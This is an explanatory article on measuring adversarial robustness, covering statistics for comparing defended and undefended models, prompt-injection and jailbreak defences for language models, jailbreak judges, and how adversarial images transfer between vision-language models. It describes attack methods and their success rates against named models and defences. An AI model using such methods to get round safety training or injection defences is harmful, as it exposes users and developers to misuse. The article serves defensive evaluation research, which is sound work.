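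*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) uses the harder comparison, with a baseline that is already defended. It reports that adding its module, A3, to an adversarially trained ResNet-18 raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 4.99% across a group of attacks, with a modest loss of clean accuracy. This gain sounds far less impressive than one over an undefended network would, but it is a much better measure of what A3 contributes.

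### Sampling error

Gains of a few points are hard to distinguish from chance. If a model gets a share p of n randomly chosen images right, the standard error of that share is

√( p(1 − p) / n )

The standard error is the typical difference between the accuracy on the sample and the accuracy on all images of that kind. For example, RobustBench's tutorial runs a shortened version of AutoAttack on 50 CIFAR-10 images, and the network gets 52% right. The same network scores 59.53% under the full attack on the whole test set. The shortened attack seems to do more damage, but the standard error for 50 images is about 7 points, so the difference could easily be chance.

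Suppose an adversarially trained baseline gets 40% of 1,000 attacked images right and a new defence gets 44% of another 1,000 right. The standard error of the difference is

√( 0.44 × 0.56 / 1,000 + 0.40 × 0.60 / 1,000 ) ≈ 0.022

The gain of 4 points is therefore only 1.8 standard errors. The 95% confidence interval for the gain, which extends about two standard errors each way, runs from −0.3 to 8.3 points and so includes zero.

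This formula fails for undefended models that get every image wrong, because it gives a standard error of zero. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) instead uses Wilson intervals, which still work near 0% and 100%. For a model that gets none of 1,000 images right, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 0% to about 0.4%.

Low baselines also make relative gains look large. A rise from 1% to 4% is an increase of 300%, but only 3 more images in every 100. *ARMOR++* (2026) therefore reports relative changes only alongside the difference in percentage points.

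### Testing both models on the same images

Researchers usually test both models on the same images, which makes the comparison more precise because an easy sample tends to help both models.

*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) gives AutoAttack results for a sample of 1,000 ImageNet images. Eleven of its networks also appear in the RobustBench tables, and all eleven score 0.5 to 2.0 points higher on this sample. The sample was probably a little easier than the one RobustBench used.

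The differences between networks changed much less. Two WideResNet-50-2 networks scored 40.0% and 42.4% on the sample and 38.14% and 40.60% on RobustBench, so the gap was about 2.4 points both times. Comparing the weaker network's sample score with the stronger one's RobustBench score would have given a gap of only 0.6 points.

McNemar's test makes use of this pairing. It ignores the images that both models get right or both get wrong. Let b be the number that only the defended model gets right, and c the number that only the baseline gets right. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) gives the statistic as

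χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

If the models are equally accurate, this exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time. A gain of 4 points on 1,000 images means that b − c is 40, but the strength of the evidence depends on how often the models disagree:

| Only the defended model is right | Only the baseline is right | χ² |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20 | 20.0 |
| 264 | 224 | 3.3 |

In the top row, chance would produce a difference this large less than once in 100,000 tests. The bottom row assumes that the two models' successes on an image are independent. Its result is not significant and agrees with the calculation for independent samples, since 1.8² is about 3.3. Images that are hard for one model are often hard for the other, so real results should usually lie between these rows.

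The test also works when each model faces its own attack, because both results still come from the same original photograph. If the models disagree on only a few images, an exact version is better, which treats each disagreement as a fair coin toss. If the defended model is right in nine of ten disagreements, the chance of a fair coin giving a result at least that lopsided, in either direction, is about 2%.

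Testing many defences makes a lucky result more likely. If a team tests twenty versions of a defence that has no effect, each on separate images, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass the 5% test. A simple correction is to divide the 5% by the number of tests, so each of the twenty would have to pass at 0.25%.

None of these calculations accounts for the error a weak attack introduces. The CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images, so the standard error for the MeanSparse network is about 0.4 points. Its published accuracies under a weaker and a stronger attack differ by 2.2 points, about five times the standard error, and testing more images under the weaker attack would not have narrowed the gap.

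## Do these comparisons work for language and vision-language models?

The four-cell comparison also works for language models, but the cells are harder to fill in and interpret. A language model writes free text instead of choosing a label, so someone has to judge whether an attack succeeded. An attack can also fail even when the model doesn't perform its task correctly.

### The four cells for a language model

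Two kinds of attack are common. In a jailbreak, a user tries to get help that the developer trained the model to refuse. In a prompt injection, someone else puts instructions into material that the model reads for the user, such as a web page or an email.

The clean column becomes performance on ordinary tasks, and the attack column becomes the attack success rate. Shkolnikov (2026), in *Composable Trust for Language Models*, reports all four cells for a prompt-injection defence on the model Gemma 4 26B. The defence has the model restate each less trusted passage as plain facts before it answers:

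| | Clean-task quality | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Without the defence | 77% | 73% |
| With the defence | 73% | 6% |

The gain under attack is 67 points. The loss on clean tasks is only one task in 30, from 23 to 22, and so few tasks can't measure it precisely. The break-even calculation also needs a value for k, the harm of an error under attack relative to an error on a clean task, because following an attacker's instruction may do far more harm than answering a question badly.

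### Refusals can look like robustness

If an image classifier always returns a label, it either gets an attacked image right or gets it wrong. A language model can also do neither what the attacker wants nor what the user wants. Suppose two models each receive 100 tasks that contain an injected instruction:

| | Follows the injection | Completes the user's task | Does neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10 | 85 | 5 |
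| Model B | 2 | 30 | 68 |

Model B has the lower attack success rate but is much less useful. Testing on clean tasks would not reveal this if Model B refuses only when a text looks suspicious. A full comparison therefore needs a third column for performance on the user's task during an attack.

A refusal may also come from the model's existing safety training rather than the defence under test. To reduce this problem, Shkolnikov used injections that ask for harmless, ordinary words, which are unlikely to trigger a refusal.

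### What counts as undefended?

An undefended image classifier has usually had no training against attacks. A released chat model usually has, because its developer has trained it to refuse harmful requests. "Undefended" then only means "without the added defence", and there are at least three possible baselines:

- The model before its refusal training shows how much protection all the defences give together.
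- The released model shows what the added defence offers to someone who already uses that model.
- The released model, fine-tuned on the same data as the defended one but without its other changes, shows what those changes contribute.

The choice of undefended model can affect a defence's measured gain more than the defence itself does. Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, placed jailbreak prompts in text that their defence treats as untrusted. The paper calls its undefended models "base pretrained", but they are released models already trained to follow instructions. Without the defence, the jailbreaks succeeded 8.42% of the time on Llama 3 8B, 37.28% on Qwen2.5 7B and 41.04% on Mistral 7B. The defence reduced all three rates to 0.00%, so its gain ranged from 8 percentage points on Llama to 41 on Mistral.

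Refusal training may give little protection against prompt injection, where the injected instruction is often harmless in itself. Llama 3 resisted the jailbreaks best, but it still followed 32.5% of the injections in one of the paper's tests.

### The provenance-aware transformer

Zhang, Huang and Gu propose the provenance-aware transformer, a defence that labels every token (a word or part of a word) with its source: the operator's instructions, the model's own text, the user's input or untrusted outside text. The application assigns the labels, so the model does not have to infer the source from the wording.

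The labels change the model's attention, the calculation that decides how much each token draws on the tokens before it. The score for token i drawing on token j becomes

score = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d + B(rᵢ, rⱼ)

Here qᵢ and kⱼ are lists of d numbers computed from the two tokens, and rᵢ and rⱼ are their source labels. The first term is standard. The second, B, starts out strongly negative when the model's own text or the user's input draws on untrusted text, and close to zero otherwise. Because the model converts scores to weights with an exponential function, a B of −10 would divide a token's relative weight by about 22,000.

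The researchers tested Llama 3 8B with two attacks, GCG and NeuExe, that use the model's gradients. They also had another language model compare answers to 805 ordinary prompts with those of the released model, correcting for length. A win rate of 50% means equal quality. All figures are percentages:

| | GCG success | NeuExe success | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released model | 50.71 | 48.44 | 50 (by definition) |
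| Fine-tuned on the same data | 3.19 | 19.69 | 58.1 |
| Provenance-aware | 1.44 | 1.56 | 48.8 |

The paper's text gives slightly different figures for NeuExe, a fall from 47.81% to 0.87%, but the discrepancy does not affect the conclusion.

The middle row is the fairest baseline for the new architecture. Fine-tuning alone accounts for 47.5 points of the 49.3-point fall in GCG success, so the source labels and attention changes add less than 2 points. They add about 18 points against NeuExe, and they also help with injections unlike those in training. On one dataset of such injections, the fine-tuned Mistral 7B followed 17.77% and the provenance-aware version followed 0.03%.

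Task performance looks less favourable against this baseline. The provenance-aware Llama 3 roughly matches the released model, but its win rate is 9.3 points below the fine-tuned model's. The paper calls the provenance-aware and fine-tuned models statistically indistinguishable, but with 805 prompts the standard error of each win rate should be only about 1.8 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. On Mistral 7B, the provenance-aware version did better than the fine-tuned one (42.7% against 28.0%), but both were worse than the released model.

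### What the tests leave out

The adaptive tests cover one model and two attacks, both gradient-based. The defence removes nearly all of the untrusted text's influence on the answer, which also shrinks the gradient available to an attacker. If it removes all of that influence, no wording can change the answer, and the missing gradient reflects real robustness. If a little influence remains, the attacks may have failed because of gradient masking. A gradient-free search would help distinguish these cases.

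The tests also assume that the source labels are correct, and the labels in the training examples are unrealistically precise. The researchers inserted each injection into a passage labelled as trusted and labelled only the injection as untrusted. A real application often knows only that a whole web page came from outside. Zhang, Huang and Gu acknowledge that labelling the whole page as untrusted makes the model suppress the useful content too. The 805 ordinary prompts do not measure this loss, because they do not test whether the model can use documents labelled as untrusted, for example by summarising a web page.

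*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) gives good reason to want broader tests. Its attacks, adapted to 12 published defences, got past most of them more than 90% of the time, although most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero.

### No agreed budget

In image classification, two teams that both use a budget of 8/255 know they allowed the same changes. Text has no equivalent budget, because changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence and a long injected passage may look normal on a web page. In prompt injection, the attacker can often write anything in the part of the input they control.

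Researchers instead limit the attacker's effort, for example by capping attempts or computing time, but they do not agree on the limits. Zhang, Huang and Gu ran each attack for 2,000 steps, while Shkolnikov gave an adaptive attacker a budget of 10 in each scenario and found that the defence held 87% of the time. We can't tell from these numbers which test was harder, because they measure different things. Nasr and colleagues found no common evaluation procedure across the 12 defences they examined, and they warn against using their results to rank the defences.

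Within one study, researchers can still plot each model's results against the number of attempts, just as image researchers plot accuracy against ε.

### Success depends on the judge

Nobody can list every answer that would count as a successful jailbreak, so researchers usually have another model judge the answers. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared such judges with human ratings of 596 answers. A classifier built for the task detected 97.4% of the harmful answers, but 16.5% of the answers it flagged were harmless. Three general chat models detected only 6% to 65% of the harmful answers. With the worst of them as judge, an attack that succeeds 40% of the time would appear to succeed about 3% of the time.

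Suppose an attack's true success rate is s, and the judge detects a share r of the successes and wrongly flags a share f of the failures. The measured rate is

measured success = r · s + f · (1 − s)

Suppose a judge counts 95% of true successes as successes (r) and also counts 5% of failures as successes (f). If a defence lowers the true success rate from 50% to 1%, the measured rate falls from 50% to 5.9%. The defence looks worse than it is, and 84% of the remaining "successes" are judging errors. The comparison is still useful if r and f are the same for both models, because the measured drop in success rate is then the true drop multiplied by r − f, which is 0.9 here.

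But a defence can change how a model writes, and with it the judge's error rates. Shkolnikov scored the same defence in three ways. The table shows the share of attacks resisted:

| Scoring method | Without the defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Search the answer for the word the attacker wanted | 25% | 85% |
| Judge whether the answer carries out the injection | 27% | 94% |
| Also give credit for a separate program that blocks unauthorised actions | 97.6% | 98% |

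The first method penalises the defended model for quoting the attacker's word while declining to obey. The third credits the undefended model with protection it does not have by itself. The gain is therefore 60, 67 or 0.4 points, depending on the method. The second method seems the most sensible, and its results closely matched a human rater's.

Changing the judge can also reverse a ranking. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) describes a jailbreak that, when judged by a set of rules, succeeded on 24% of requests to Claude Haiku and 40% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When ChatGPT was the judge, the rates were 64% and 36%.

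Many evaluations count an attack as successful if the judge flags any one of its attempts. More attempts then make it more likely that a false alarm is counted as a success, just as they make it more likely that a randomised defence fails by chance. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) gives an example in which an attack that relies on many attempts looked best but became the worst after a correction for false alarms.

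Which kind of error matters more depends on whether the evaluation is testing an attack or a defence. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), which compares jailbreak attacks, picks the judge with the fewest false alarms to avoid exaggerating the attacks' success. For a defence, the cautious choice is a judge that misses few successful attacks, because each miss makes the defence look better. In either case, people should check a sample of answers from both the defended and the undefended model.

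### Transfer between visual encoders

A vision-language model accepts images as well as text. In a common design, a visual encoder turns the image into lists of numbers, a small network called a projector converts these into a form the language model can use, and the language model writes the answer. The attacker can change pixel values by small amounts, so the budget ε applies again.

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* tests transfer between encoders inside one such model, LLaVA-1.5-7B. The researchers kept the projector and language model fixed and swapped only the encoder. CLIP is an ordinary encoder, and the other three have had adversarial training. With a budget of 4/255, they ran PGD on one system and tested the images on the others, using 500 image questions that every system had answered correctly before the attack. The table shows the percentage of wrong answers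 afterwards, with white-box results in bold:

| Attack built on | CLIP | FARE | TeCoA | SimCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | **35.0** | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| FARE | 2.2 | **13.8** | 7.0 | 11.6 |
| TeCoA | 0.8 | 6.4 | **13.8** | 6.2 |
| SimCLIP | 2.4 | 11.8 | 6.0 | **12.8** |

As with image classifiers, attacks built on the undefended system hardly affect the defended ones. Transfer between the robust encoders averages 8.2%. Transfer attacks between FARE and SimCLIP, which both come from unsupervised adversarial fine-tuning, work almost as well as white-box attacks.

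PGD fools ordinary image classifiers almost every time, but it succeeded on only 35.0% of questions against the undefended system, even with full access. The attack may have been too weak, or the language model may be able to answer many of the questions without relying much on the image. Testing the system with blank images would show how much the second explanation matters. Until then, the low attack success rates against the robust encoders are not good evidence that those encoders are hard to attack.

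### Why do image jailbreaks rarely transfer?

Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) studied more than 40 models in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* and found much less transfer. They looked for images that make a model comply with many different harmful requests. Every image worked on the model it was built on, and safety training of the language model did not noticeably slow the attack. But the images had little or no effect on other models, even those with the same encoder or language model. Building an image on eight models at once did not help either, unless the eight closely resembled the target.

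The few partial successes should be compared with a baseline without an attack. Schaeffer and colleagues scored answers for being both harmful and helpful. In one test, a later version of a model scored about 40% when given an image built on an early version, but it already scored about 30% without the attack. Transfer was stronger between models that started out identical and had overlapping training data, where scores rose from about 15% to between 40% and 60%. The model attacked directly scored about 87.5%.

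The two studies are compatible. Causing a wrong answer to one question is easier than getting a model to comply with many harmful requests, and the encoder experiment used the same projector throughout. Gupta and colleagues found that the projector is probably the main obstacle to transfer. No pair of models they compared represented images similarly just after the projector. When they skipped the encoder and projector and altered the representation that enters the language model, the attacks did transfer. The encoder experiment therefore removed the barrier that normally exists between separately built models.

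Later results show that altered images can mislead separately built models when the attacker only wants the model to misidentify what an image shows. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, used five public models as surrogates and a budget of 16/255 to alter photographs so that a model would describe a different picture. An attack counted as successful if GPT-4o rated the descriptions of the altered photograph and the attacker's chosen picture as similar enough. The attack succeeded 75.0% of the time on six commercial models and 66.7% on five newer ones, including Claude Opus 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6. An older attack with the same surrogates and budget succeeded only 0.1% of the time, so chance similarity cannot explain the result.

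The attacker's goal may explain why these images work with different projectors. For example, the attack makes a photograph of a dog resemble a boat to several encoders. Every projector has learned to pass on what a boat looks like, so the language model receives an ordinary description of the wrong object. A jailbreak image instead has to make the language model answer requests it would otherwise refuse, and may depend on unusual signals that another projector does not preserve.

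Transfer also depends on the pair of models. *Reorienting Adversarial Optimization for Transferable Vision-Language Attacks* (2026) tested models that match pictures with captions. Its attack had an average success rate of 47% to 71% on other models, depending on the surrogate. Attacks that transferred well from one model to another did not always transfer well in the opposite direction.

Schaeffer and colleagues do not rule out transferable image jailbreaks. *Seeing No Evil* (2026) reports partial transfer to three commercial models, with average success rates of 17% to 35% at the larger budget of 32/255.
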